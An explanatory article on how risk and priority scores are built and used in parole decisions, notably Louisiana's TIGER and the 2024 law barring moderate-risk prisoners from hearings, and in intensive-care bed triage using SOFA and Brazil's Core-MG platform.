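# Should AI systems decide parole or hospital beds? How the systems work, how well they decide, and how the public reacts

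## What parole boards and bed managers decide, and what is handed to a machine

A parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison, under supervision. A bed manager, often a doctor, decides which of several very sick patients gets the next free intensive care bed. People have long made both decisions from files, interviews and examinations. Many of them are now also given a computed number, and in a few places that number determines part of the decision before any official opens the file.

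### The parole decision

In England and Wales, a parole case starts with a dossier of reports on the prisoner, which can run to 2,000 pages. The Parole Board first reads the papers and either refuses release or sends the case to an oral hearing, where a panel questions witnesses for a day or sometimes longer. The panel then has 14 days to decide. To release a prisoner, it must be satisfied that public protection no longer requires the person to stay in prison. Cecilia French, the board's chief executive, described these steps and the legal test in the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). In 2024/25 the board refused 12,790 prisoners and released 3,872, or just under one in four, according to Russell Webster's *10 facts from the 2025 Parole Board Annual Report* (2025).

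By the time a case reaches the Parole Board, the prisoner has served the part of the sentence meant as punishment, so the Board's *About us* page can describe its decisions as "solely focused" on risk to the public. American boards weigh more than risk. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) reviewed the rules of 35 US states and found that all of them require the board to consider the seriousness of the crime, the applicant's criminal history, or both. Six boards must also ask whether release would make the crime look less serious or weaken respect for the law. A forecast of behaviour cannot answer that question, because it concerns how much punishment the crime deserves.

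Boards also consider whether a prisoner has changed. A former chief executive of the Parole Board told the House of Commons that panels want to know how a prisoner differs from the person who committed the offence, and about half of the state statutes in Wang's review mention conduct, courses or treatment in prison. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the US Supreme Court borrowed a scholar's phrase to say that the decision depends on "what a man is and what he may become". A score that estimates the chance of reoffending provides a forecast but does not measure what punishment the prisoner deserves, and it may also miss change if it uses only the person's past. Basing the decision on such a score alone would therefore leave out more of what a board is supposed to consider in Montana, one of Wang's six states, than in England.

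A parole board can go wrong by releasing someone who then commits a serious crime. In its *Review Committee Review of 2022/2023*, the Parole Board lists murder among the possible offences and concedes that its decisions "cannot be risk free". The board puts the rate of serious further offences at about 0.5%. On its website, it appears to mean 0.5% of the people it releases, but French spoke of 0.5% of all its decisions, which would be more than three times as many crimes.

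A parole board can also go wrong by keeping in prison someone who would have harmed nobody. That person loses years of life, a family goes without a parent or a child, and the public pays for the cell. In the United States, the wait for another hearing ranges from one to 15 years, depending on the state. These errors are very hard to count because a prisoner cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble if released. After a serious further offence, the English board convenes a committee to find out what went wrong, but nothing comparable alerts it to a needless refusal. In March 2025, according to figures given to the UK Parliament, 1,012 people serving indeterminate sentences "for public protection" were still waiting for their first release. Some of them may well be dangerous, but we cannot tell from the figures how many are not.

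Whether it is worse to release a prisoner wrongly or to detain one wrongly is a political question, and ministers have treated it as one. The foreword to the UK government's *Root and Branch Review of the Parole System* objected that the release test had drifted into a balancing exercise between prisoner and public. It argued that prisoners should stay in prison unless someone could show that they no longer posed a risk of serious reoffending. A computer can apply such a preference very consistently, but a person has to choose it first.

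### The bed decision

Doctors weigh several criteria when admitting patients to intensive care. Guideline Central's *ICU Admission, Discharge, and Triage Guidelines* lists the patient's condition and diagnosis, the beds available, the prognosis and the potential to benefit from treatment. These criteria can favour different patients. The sickest person in the queue may be the least likely to survive even with a bed, while someone with better prospects might manage a few more hours on an ordinary ward. Ranking patients by expected survival involves a judgement about what beds are for. Aquino, analysing guidelines written for the Covid-19 pandemic, found little or no advice on how to reconcile such criteria, and argued that the guidelines treated medical criteria as more objective than they are.

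If a doctor overestimates a patient's need, that patient gets a bed he doesn't need while someone else waits. If the doctor underestimates it, a gravely ill person may die waiting. The choices get harsher when a surge fills the wards. Medical Xpress (2021) described a pandemic plan that would give further categories of adults lower priority once critical care was 95% full, and noted that clinicians may then have to refuse treatment to people who would normally receive it.

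Parole has no fixed number of places, so a board could release everyone it sees in a week, or no one. Crowding does put pressure on the system. The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) reports that the UK is releasing about 4,500 people early under a scheme meant to relieve crowding, and statutes in Alabama and Idaho refer to keeping prison space for the most serious or highest-risk people. But releasing one prisoner does not prevent a board from releasing another. Giving an intensive-care bed to one patient makes it unavailable to others, so a wrong decision about one patient usually means a wrong decision about another.

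A prisoner refused parole will normally get another hearing, even if it is a long way off, but a patient refused a bed tonight may die before anyone reconsiders. The decisions also require different forecasts. A bed manager estimates how an illness will progress with and without treatment, while a parole board estimates how a person will behave over months or years, which depends on their own choices and on housing, work and supervision that nobody has arranged yet.

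### What "AI" covers

The label "AI system" covers tools of very different complexity. The simplest is a point table, which adds up points for facts such as each earlier conviction or being under 25. A regression formula is more complex. Statisticians use records of past cases to estimate how strongly each fact was associated with the outcome, then use those weights to turn a new person's facts into a probability. Machine-learning models search for patterns among many more variables, often in combinations too complex to write out on paper. Language models, the newest of these tools, write and summarize text.

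Most of the tools used directly in these decisions are of the simpler kinds. In some American states, Wang writes, the parole guidelines amount to one worksheet and one score. Officials do not agree on whether to call such tools AI, so the label is a poor guide to what a tool does. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) classifies OASys, which has estimated reoffending risk in England and Wales since 2002, as a statistical tool and not as AI. The US Justice Department's inventory for 2025 lists PATTERN, which estimates the same kind of risk for American prisoners, as "agentic" AI, a term normally kept for software that carries out tasks by itself (FedScoop, *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*).

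So far, language models have been used for paperwork. Justice Transcribe, a tool that transcribes and summarises probation meetings in England and Wales, handled more than 800,000 of them between October 2025 and June 2026. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, credits it with speeding up the probation service's part in the early releases. The Parole Board is considering using AI to condense its dossiers. Its *Business Plan 2026-2028 on a page* limits AI to "low risk administrative work" and better access to information, and keeps professional judgement central. It is debatable whether condensing a dossier is low-risk, because a panel member short of time may never read what the summary left out.

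### Scores and their errors

A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, reconvicted or returned to prison within a set period. A priority score ranks patients waiting for the same scarce bed, organ or machine. A cut-off is the score at which people begin to be treated differently.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prison system estimates a 40% risk of reoffending for 50 people and a 10% risk for another 50, with the cut-off between the two, and then releases all 100.

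| Rating before release | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (40% risk) | 20 | 30 (false positives) | 50 |
| Low (10% risk) | 5 (false negatives) | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

A false positive is a person flagged as high risk who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a person rated low risk who does reoffend, or a hospital patient rated low priority who was gravely ill. Calibration means that predicted risks match actual rates, so about 40% of people given a 40% risk have the predicted outcome.

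The tool in the table is perfectly calibrated, yet most of the people it flags would not have reoffended. The experts ProPublica consulted about Louisiana's parole score made the same point, that a tool may correctly predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend without identifying which 40. The error rate also depends on which group is used as the total. The 30 false positives are 60% of everyone flagged, but 40% of everyone who did not reoffend. Both figures are correct, and opposing sides in a dispute tend to quote different ones.

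Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A cut-off above 40% flags nobody, which removes all 30 false positives but leaves 25 false negatives. A cut-off below 10% flags everyone, including the 75 who would have done nothing. Calibration can also worsen over time, and McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that the English tools need to be revalidated as patterns of offending change.

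The cut-off score for a hospital bed changes with the number of free beds and waiting patients, without anyone resetting it. If ten patients are waiting and three beds are free, the cut-off falls between the third and fourth patients in the ranking. If only one bed is free an hour later, the cut-off will be different. A patient can therefore wait a long time on a busy night with a score that would have got them admitted on a quiet one.

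### Three ways of using a score

In 2021 the Louisiana parole board heard the case of Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years on drug and gun charges. The state's scoring tool, TIGER, rated him a moderate risk. The prison warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. ProPublica, which reported the case, found him almost four years later sober and driving a truck. In advisory use like this, an official sees the score but can decide otherwise. The bed platform that the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais launched in May 2026 is also advisory, at least according to *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, an article from the state's own news service, Agência Minas. The software generates priority indicators, and regulating doctors, who review transfer requests and assign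 beds remotely, assess each case.

In gatekeeping, the score alone determines whether a case reaches a human decision-maker. Louisiana adopted this approach in a 2024 law that bars prisoners rated moderate or high risk from a parole hearing. The board could previously set aside Allen's rating, but now that rating would prevent him from getting a hearing.

In a fully automatic system, no official makes the final decision in any case. Nebraska had such a system in the 1970s, without software. The Supreme Court recorded in *Greenholtz* that a prisoner there was paroled automatically after serving the maximum term less credits for good behaviour, whatever the board thought of him. Automation can therefore work in the prisoner's favour. Hawaii comes close to a modern version, since its board must parole anyone who scores as low-risk on a risk assessment, unless the person meets certain exceptions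 or the board shows good cause to refuse.

Gatekeeping is closer to full automation than the word suggests. In Louisiana, a prisoner with a low score still has to persuade a parole board, but a moderate score alone is enough to deny parole.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Whether people trust an AI system and whether officials follow it are separate questions, though they are often treated as one. Trust is an attitude, such as the confidence a prisoner, a nurse or a voter has in a score. Reliance is what officials do once they have the score. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool in the place where it is used, and somebody has to show it by measuring the tool's errors on the kind of people it will rate, and measuring them again later.

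Any of these can exist without the others. Parole boards in Alabama and West Virginia have guidelines that recommend release for a certain share of applicants, but they released far fewer in every month of the data Wang examined. Whatever the members think of the guidelines, they do not rely on them much. In Louisiana, by contrast, the law requires the board to rely on the score, and a member who doubts a moderate score no longer has a hearing at which to say so.

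Trustworthiness is the hardest of these to establish, and for intensive care in a crisis the evidence is limited. For *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026), a 21-member panel searched for studies on how to choose among patients when beds run out. The panel found too little evidence to recommend a formal triage tool over having none, or to say whether clinicians' judgement does better than a rule based on time.

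## How a parole risk score is built and used

To build a parole risk score, researchers collect the records of thousands of former prisoners, note what was on file about each one on the day of release, and find out who reoffended. They then look for facts that were more common among those who reoffended, and use those facts to rate people who are still in prison.

Louisiana's tool, TIGER, draws on 15 years of data about more than 100,000 people released there. A sociologist and a lawyer at Louisiana State University developed it, according to the university's article *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). For PATTERN, the federal tool, government researchers used the records of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015 (Hamilton, 2022).

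### Choosing what to predict

The researchers first have to decide what counts as reoffending and how long to watch for it. According to the CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020), police rearrest two-thirds of people within three years of their release from an American jail or prison, and half return to jail or prison for a new crime or a parole violation. The same people would therefore get an average risk of about 67% from a tool that predicts rearrest and 50% from one that predicts reimprisonment.

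Georgia's parole board predicts whether a person will be arrested for a felony within three years of release, according to *Parole Consideration, Eligibility & Guidelines*. Louisiana's usual recidivism rate counts returns to prison within five years. Some people return to prison for missing a curfew or failing a drug test, so a score that predicts returns partly predicts how strict parole officers will be.

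A longer follow-up records more reoffending but relies on older data. A 2026 study that tracks people for five years after release can only include those who left prison by 2021. Policing, drug laws and the job market may all have changed since then.

### Turning records into a probability

The usual regression formula is the logistic kind, whose result always lies between 0 and 1. Here is a small version with three inputs and invented weights:

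z = −1.0 + (0.15 × earlier convictions) − (0.04 × age at first arrest) + (0.8 if parole was ever revoked)

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

A computer calculates the weights. It starts with a trial set, uses it to calculate a risk for every former prisoner in the data, and compares these risks with what each person went on to do. It then adjusts the weights until the formula makes the recorded outcomes as probable as it can. A positive weight means the fact was associated with more reoffending, and a negative weight means it was associated with less, but neither shows that the fact caused the difference.

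Now take a man with four earlier convictions who was 20 at his first arrest and once had his parole revoked.

| Input | His value | Weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −1.0 |
| Earlier convictions | 4 | 0.15 | +0.6 |
| Age at first arrest | 20 | −0.04 | −0.8 |
| Parole ever revoked | Yes (1) | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | −0.4 |

With z at −0.4, his risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.4), or about 40%. Without the revocation, z would be −1.2 and his risk about 23%. Even if he spends the next ten years earning a degree and staying out of fights, his risk stays at 40%, because all three inputs describe things that happened before he arrived.

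Researchers also need to check that the formula works on people whose records were not used to build it. Tim Reling, who works on TIGER, told LSU that newer versions with separate formulas for men and women go through ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers split the records into ten parts, fit the formula on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test.

The Georgia State Board of Pardons and Paroles (2023) publishes the real weights it uses. In its formula for men, confirmed gang membership has the largest weight, 0.548. Each earlier felony arrest adds 0.093, and each year of age on entering prison subtracts 0.049. If these weights work like those in the invented formula, the odds of reoffending for a man who enters prison at 55 are less than a quarter of those for an otherwise identical man who enters at 25.

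Georgia also counts some behaviour in prison. A violent disciplinary charge adds 0.443 to a man's score, nearly as much as five earlier felony arrests. But the sheet has no entry for finishing a course or for years of good conduct, so neither can improve his score. The women's formula gives its heaviest weight, 0.585, to an earlier arrest for a drug felony, which the men's formula doesn't count separately. The weights only reflect which factors were associated with rearrest in the data, and don't imply that the board considers drug crime more serious when a woman commits it.

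### From a probability to a band

Officials often see a band such as "low", "moderate" or "high" instead of the percentage. Suppose "low" means a risk below 30% and "moderate" means 30% to 60%. The man in the example is moderate at 40%, but he would have been low without the revocation. A person at 31% gets the same label as a person at 59%, but a different label from a person at 29%, whose risk is almost the same.

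The data can show how many people in each risk band reoffended, but someone has to choose the cutoffs between bands. Louisiana's current statute, *RS 15:574.2*, requires a "low-risk level designation" from a validated instrument that the head of the corrections department approves. It sets no percentage cutoff and does not mention TIGER.

The choice of instrument can therefore determine how many people get a hearing. Before TIGER, Louisiana used LARNA, a 13-question tool that rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk. TIGER put most of them on the low-risk side. If the state still used LARNA, the same statute would deny most prisoners a hearing.

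LSU says that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for LARNA, but does not explain how it measured accuracy. If it means the share of correct forecasts, 62% is a poor result. Between 42% and 47% of Louisiana's parolees were returning to prison in those years, so predicting "no return" for everybody would have been right 53% to 58% of the time. An 80% rate would be much better, but the tool would still be wrong about one person in five, and the figure does not show how many of those people it rated too high.

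### What TIGER was for

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The corrections department and the university built it with a $1.75 million federal grant and meant it to match prisoners with services. Keith Nordyke, the lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that the "whole purpose" was "to slow down the revolving door", and that the prisons would give the most counselling, therapy and job training to the people at highest risk.

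Federal records describe the same plan. In 2017, the US Justice Department awarded Louisiana $999,986 to develop TIGER further and pilot it (Bureau of Justice Assistance, 2017). The grant was meant to fund services for 1,000 people at moderate to high risk in ten parishes (Louisiana's counties) and halve the rate at which people returned to prison. The state now bars people in those two risk bands, moderate and high, from parole hearings.

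The corrections department brought TIGER into parole decisions in 2018, and at first it often helped prisoners. Law students at the university cited low scores when they argued for a client's release. In 2016, before the rollout, Andrew Hundley, who was serving a life sentence for a murder he committed at 15, won parole with the help of a low score that the developers had calculated for his hearing. LSU credits TIGER with helping to cut the prison population by almost a quarter between 2017 and 2021. But Louisiana also passed laws in 2017 to release more people, and the article does not separate the two effects.

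The inputs ProPublica lists are a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana-related convictions and earlier parole revocations. Some inputs, such as drug convictions, differ by race for reasons other than behaviour. Most of the tool's inputs are facts about the past that cannot change, and none records what a person has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. That gap is tolerable when the score is used to plan services, because staff mainly need to know who is likely to struggle after release. It is a bigger problem in a parole decision, where the board is supposed to ask whether the person has changed.

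Such a score also ranks crimes differently from how most people would. Nordyke said that when the developers reviewed the 15 years of releases, they found that no one convicted of second-degree murder had returned to prison. People with drug problems returned often. A tool that forecasts returns to prison will therefore tend to favour an ageing murderer over an addict who keeps getting arrested for possession, and that forecast may be correct.

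### The 2024 law

State senator Patrick McMath introduced the change as Senate Bill 5, in a special session on crime that Governor Jeff Landry called. The House passed it by 72 votes to 31, and Landry signed it on 5 March 2024, according to Plural Policy's *SB 5* (2024), a legislative tracking page. It took effect on 1 August 2024. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after that date, so the risk-score rule applies to people who were already in the system.

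ProPublica describes the score as the sole measure of eligibility for parole. That is slightly too strong. The legislature's official summary, *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), lists five conditions:

- no major disciplinary offence in the previous 36 months
- 100 hours of pre-release courses, if the prison offers them
- treatment for substance abuse, where it applies
- a literacy, basic education, job-skills or high-school equivalency programme
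- a low-risk rating

A prisoner who meets all five conditions still needs a unanimous vote of the panel. Conduct in prison counts under the law, but only as an additional requirement, so good conduct cannot make up for a moderate score. The score is also the only one of the five conditions that a prisoner can do little or nothing to meet.

The Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 195* (2010) already listed a low-risk rating among the conditions for parole, in almost the same words as the 2024 law. At that time, the rating made parole easier to get but was not required. The *2013 Louisiana Laws* (2013) let two members of a three-member panel grant parole in some cases, and prisoners outside those cases could still be released by a unanimous vote. The board freed Alonzo Allen, a moderate-risk prisoner, by such a vote in 2021. The 2024 law requires every prisoner to have both a low-risk rating and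 a unanimous vote.

About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though some of them were not eligible for parole anyway. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the prisoner's score.

One of these hearings was Calvin Alexander's. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. After the board advised him to improve himself, he took anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. The board was due to hear his case in September 2024, and his daughter had made up a room for him in her home in New Orleans. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to him that his moderate score had made him ineligible.

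Alexander had been on parole once before, after a conviction for drug possession in 1994, and had broken its terms by drinking and staying out after curfew. Parole violations count heavily in a TIGER score. His current condition doesn't seem to count at all, since none of the inputs that ProPublica lists would cover his being 70, blind and in a wheelchair. In Georgia, being about 55 when this sentence began would have lowered his score considerably. Officials had told him that he could do nothing to change the score.

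We don't know whether the board would have released him. He had a long record and had failed on parole before, and some board members had refused everyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it. But he lost the chance to have anyone weigh that record against his current condition.

### What a bar does to 100 people

Suppose a perfectly calibrated score gives each of 100 prisoners a 40% risk of reoffending, and state law bars all of them from parole. On average, 40 of them would have reoffended after release and 60 would not have. The score can't be used to identify those 60, because it is the same for everyone.

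A hearing might help to tell them apart, because a panel can ask about a job offer, an illness or a family that has agreed to take the person in, none of which is in the formula. Panels may not use this information well, but a bar prevents them from using it at all.

Keeping the 60 people who would have stayed out of trouble on parole locked up also costs money. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) puts the yearly cost of a state prisoner at about $37,000 and the cost of parole supervision at about $2,200. Holding all 60 for one extra year would cost roughly $2.1 million more than supervising them on parole.

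The 40 who would have reoffended do not stay in prison for ever. Many prisoners in Louisiana earn "good time", which takes days off a sentence, and the state must release them when the shortened sentence ends, whatever their score. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole describes a new effort to review people whose scores bar them from a parole hearing but who will soon leave on good time. The board cannot stop these releases and can only set conditions of supervision. For this group, the bar on hearings delays release, and the state gives up its chance to decide who should leave first.

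### The argument for the law

McMath's main argument, which he made to a Senate committee in February 2024, was that hopeless applications were crowding the board's schedule and delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. A screen could save a lot of time if the people it removed had almost no chance of parole. But ProPublica found that the board's caseload had already fallen 40% between 2016 and 2023, and Allen's case shows that a prisoner with a moderate score could be released.

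Landry blamed lenient sentences and early release for violent crime and appealed to the feelings of victims, saying "the revolving door is insulting". Nordyke used the same image to explain why TIGER should bring prisoners more help. The board now says the reforms express the will of Louisiana's citizens and reserve parole for people who can clearly show that they have changed and pose little risk.

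The state's own figures weaken the safety argument. Within five years, 22.2% of people released on parole returned to prison, compared with 40.3% of those who left at the end of their sentences. The board presumably picked safer people for parole, so the gap doesn't prove that parole reduces crime. But it does suggest that the board was fairly good at picking them, and that there was little reason to blame people on parole for a crime wave.

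Corrections officials argued for using scores well before the law. Rhett Covington, an assistant secretary of the department and a former parole officer, recalled that officers once had nothing to go on except their experience "and the biases that came along with that". A formula gives two people with the same record the same score, whoever is on duty. That is a good reason to show a board the score, but it doesn't explain why the board should hear no other evidence.

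### Why paroles fell

Louisiana released an average of 32 people a month on parole in 2023, and six a month in the first months after the law took effect in August 2024. The score does not appear to explain the whole drop. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole counts 71 grants of parole in 2024, which is also about six a month, and seven of those twelve months came before the new rule. Unless the two counts measure different things, parole had already fallen sharply by the time the score became a condition. In 2025, the first full year under the rule, grants rose to 114.

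By then, Landry, who took office in January 2024, had appointed five of the board's seven members. Verite News found that the number of people paroled fell from 858 in the two years before he took office to 185 in his first two years.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% |

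At the board's old grant rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people, but the board freed 185. Far fewer people reached the board, and those who did had about half the chance of parole they would have had before.

The score can explain only the shortage of hearings, and only part of it, because it stops people before they reach the board. The law also raised the required period without a major disciplinary offence from one year to three, and it made many people convicted of violent or sexual crimes wait five years after a refusal before trying again. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says that the 2017 reforms had widened the pool of people eligible for release and that this pool had since been exhausted. The people left in prison were harder cases, with the share convicted of violent crimes rising from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025.

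The cancelled hearings give a rough idea of the score's own effect. Seventy cancellations in four and a half months is about 16 a month. If the earlier board would have freed half of these people, which is a generous assumption for prisoners with moderate and high scores, the rule prevented about eight releases a month, compared with a total drop of 26. The true effect may be larger, because this estimate leaves out people who never got a hearing date.

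For prisoners who did reach the board, the requirement of a unanimous vote often decided the outcome. Tyrone Charles had served 30 years of a 50-year sentence for armed robbery when a three-member panel heard his case in July 2025. Under the new law, he needed a low-risk rating to get that hearing. Two members voted to release him and one voted against, so he stayed in prison.

Forecasts also cover much more than the effects of the score. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, cite a prediction by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons. In Landry's first two years the population grew by about 1,700 from roughly 28,000. That is much slower than the forecast doubling would require,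 but the abolition of parole for new crimes will take years to have its full effect.

### Courts and amendments since 2024

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the risk-score rule, although several legal scholars think it may unlawfully increase punishment after the fact. In March 2026, the Louisiana Supreme Court held in *Clifford McGraw v. Tim Hooper, Warden* that only the district court in East Baton Rouge can review disputes about parole. It threw out a New Orleans judge's order to release a man convicted of murder in 1975. The case did not involve TIGER, but a prisoner who wanted to challenge a TIGER rating would presumably have to sue in the same district court.

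Legislators have kept the rule and extended some of the conditions around it. In 2025 they applied the three-year disciplinary requirement to more groups, including prisoners over 60 who have served at least ten years (*Résumé Digest Act 158 (HB 208)*, 2025). In 2026 they removed duplicate wording from the parole rules for people who committed their crimes as juveniles. Those rules now refer to the general list of conditions, which still includes the low-risk rating (*Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)*, 2026).

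A few changes went the other way. People who receive conditional parole now have 24 months instead of nine to finish their required courses, according to Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026). Hundley, who now runs that organisation, supported the change but did not see it or the year's other reforms as a sign of "a broader change in direction".

### How other prison systems use scores

According to experts ProPublica consulted, no other state uses a risk score to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population. Alabama's parole board also calculates a score for each applicant, but the board says its guidelines "are not mandatory" (*Alabama Parole Board Releases Revised Guidelines*, 2025).

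New York's parole board uses COMPAS, a commercial tool that combines a person's criminal record with answers to a questionnaire. It produces separate scales for risks, such as rearrest, and for needs, such as help with drug use or family support. The board must consider the results but can decide against them. Under the state's parole regulations, if the board refuses to release someone whose scores favor release, it must identify the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to that person. A high score does not prevent a hearing.

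California's prisons have used COMPAS to assign recidivism scores for at least a decade. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the state first listed the tool as a high-risk system in its second annual survey of automated systems. In the first survey, the state said it had no such systems, although the corrections department had already reported using software to predict how people would behave after release. The prisons also use the California Static Risk Assessment, which estimates the chance of a new felony arrest from age, sex and criminal record. As in Louisiana, most of these facts cannot change. But California has used the two tools together to decide who gets priority for rehabilitation courses, and a moderate or high rating moves a prisoner up that list.

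PATTERN has a similar purpose in federal prisons. The First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, required the Bureau of Prisons to assess each prisoner's risks and needs and to assign programmes accordingly. The tool has separate versions for men and women, predicts general and violent reoffending, and sorts people into four risk levels. Unlike TIGER, as ProPublica describes it, PATTERN includes items that can change during a sentence, so prisoners can work towards a lower level. The Act also makes it easier for people at the lower levels to use credits from their programmes towards an earlier transfer out of prison.

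The Justice Department's 2025 inventory labels PATTERN "agentic", but nothing in Hamilton's description of the tool resembles an agent. The developers used boosted regression, which builds a forecast by adding up many small corrections, to produce a score. The inventory's date for the tool is also misleading. According to FedScoop, the inventory dates PATTERN's use from July 2025, but the department published its plans for the assessment system in a 2019 report, *The First Step Act of 2018*, and Hamilton's account of the finished tool dates from 2022. The July 2025 date may refer to a new version.

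The same inventory lists BRAVO, which predicts misconduct by newly admitted federal prisoners and assigns them to a security level. Michigan's December 2026 pilot also sets prison security levels and does not decide parole.

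## How a hospital-bed priority score is built and used

Like Louisiana's TIGER, the best-known score in intensive care was created for a different purpose. Jean-Louis Vincent and colleagues published SOFA (now short for Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) in 1996 to track organ failure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They said the score was meant to describe complications, not to predict outcomes. Other researchers soon found that patients with higher scores died more often. When health planners later needed a quick way to rank patients in a pandemic, many chose SOFA.

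### Adding up a SOFA score

To calculate a SOFA score, staff use blood tests and bedside measurements to rate six organ systems from 0 (working normally) to 4 (failing badly), then add up the points for a total between 0 and 24. A group of specialists agreed on the original thresholds, whereas a computer fits the weights in a parole formula to past cases. Here is the calculation for an invented patient with severe sepsis.

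| Organ system | What staff measure | Patient's value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen breathed in | 180, on a ventilator | 3 |
| Clotting | Platelets, in thousands per microlitre | 90 | 2 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, in mg/dL | 1.5 | 1 |
| Circulation | Blood pressure and the drugs that support it | Low dose of noradrenaline | 3 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 14 | 1 |
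| Kidneys | Creatinine, in mg/dL | 2.5 | 2 |
| Total | | | 12 |

Each organ counts equally toward the score, even though dialysis can replace kidney function and nothing can replace brain function. The score also depends partly on treatment. Low blood pressure alone adds one point, and starting noradrenaline adds two more.

### How pandemic protocols ranked patients

In 2006 a group of doctors in Ontario published a triage protocol for an influenza pandemic, and many later plans borrowed from it. Patients with a SOFA score of 7 or lower, or with only one failing organ, had the highest priority for intensive care. Those with scores of 8 to 11 came next. Patients who scored above 11 received other treatment or comfort care instead of an intensive care bed. The patient in the table scored 12 and would have been denied a bed. With a platelet count of 110 instead of 90, the patient would have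 scored 11 and remained eligible.

The University of Pittsburgh's model policy, written for Covid-19 in 2020, excluded nobody. It converted the SOFA score into one to four points, added two or four more for illnesses likely to shorten the patient's life, and gave priority to patients with the lowest totals. The patient in the table would get four points and be placed in the middle of three priority groups. The higher platelet count would reduce the total to three points, low enough for the top group.

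In both protocols, a high SOFA score lowers a patient's priority. The planners wanted scarce beds to save as many lives as possible, so they favoured people who would probably survive with treatment. A score built around urgency instead puts the sickest person first. Either ranking can use the same blood tests. In US hospitals, SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients.

Under the Ontario protocol, staff were to recalculate the score after 48 and 120 hours. Patients who were improving kept their priority, but some who were not could lose their bed to someone else. The rule is harsh, but it keeps staff from ranking any patient for long on a single set of tests.

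### What happens to a request in Core-MG

Core-MG, the platform Minas Gerais launched on 19 May 2026, ranks patients who need a transfer to another hospital. It replaced SUSfácil, which the state had used since 2006. In the old system, regulating doctors at 13 regional centres read each patient's details and chose a destination, according to Agência Minas' *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*. They also set the degree of priority, according to the *Tutorial para utilização do SUSfácilMG pelas Centrais de Regulação* (2023), a manual from the state health department (SES-MG). Core-MG moved the work to a single centre in Belo Horizonte, the state capital, and software now makes the first assessment of priority.

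Staff at the hospital or emergency unit treating the patient start a request by filling in mandatory clinical fields, and they can attach test results. The platform exchanges data with two national registers, one of patients and one of health facilities. Every later step depends on what the staff enter, and the state's deputy health secretary, Poliana Cardoso Lopes, has urged hospitals to fill in the fields carefully. A nurse who leaves an old blood pressure reading in place can unintentionally lower a patient's priority.

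The software uses these entries to compute what the state calls priority indicators and to give the case an initial classification. Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma* describes this step, but the state does not appear to have published the formula, its inputs or its scale.

Regulating doctors then reassess every request. The state says they consider clinical criteria, severity, the type of care the patient needs and whether a compatible bed is free. How closely they can review each request depends on how many doctors there are. If each review took five minutes, the 4,500 daily requests the state reported for the first month would take 375 hours a day. A recruitment notice reported by Agência Minas in January 2026 set a 24-hour working week for these doctors, so the state would need about 110 of them doing nothing but reviews. At ten minutes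 a review, it would need about 220.

There is also some doubt about who did the early reviews. At a legislative hearing on 1 July, Lopes acknowledged that staff without a university degree had done work related to regulation, though she said the department's current model does not include this. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026), a news report on the hearing, does not say whether any of that work involved setting priorities.

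While doctors review the cases, the platform searches for beds by comparing hospitals' capacity with the list of patients. It flags vacancies and contingency beds, using a bed map that Agência Minas says is updated three times a day. The bed must also suit the patient. Someone who needs dialysis cannot use an intensive care bed in a hospital without it, however high their score. The ranking is therefore a set of overlapping queues, and a patient near the top of the whole list may still wait because no suitable bed is free.

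Finally, a doctor at the receiving hospital examines the file and decides whether to accept the patient. Isabella Brasil Teixeira, who manages beds at a hospital in Juiz de Fora, told the state's news service that attached test results make this step easier. But requests can stall here too, and a high score does not oblige the hospital to accept the patient.

The software's role is formally advisory, because doctors can depart from its classification and no score excludes a patient from a bed. In Louisiana, by contrast, a moderate TIGER score excludes a prisoner from parole. How advisory the software is in practice depends on how often doctors change the first classification and whether the software lets them. The state does not appear to have published figures on either point.

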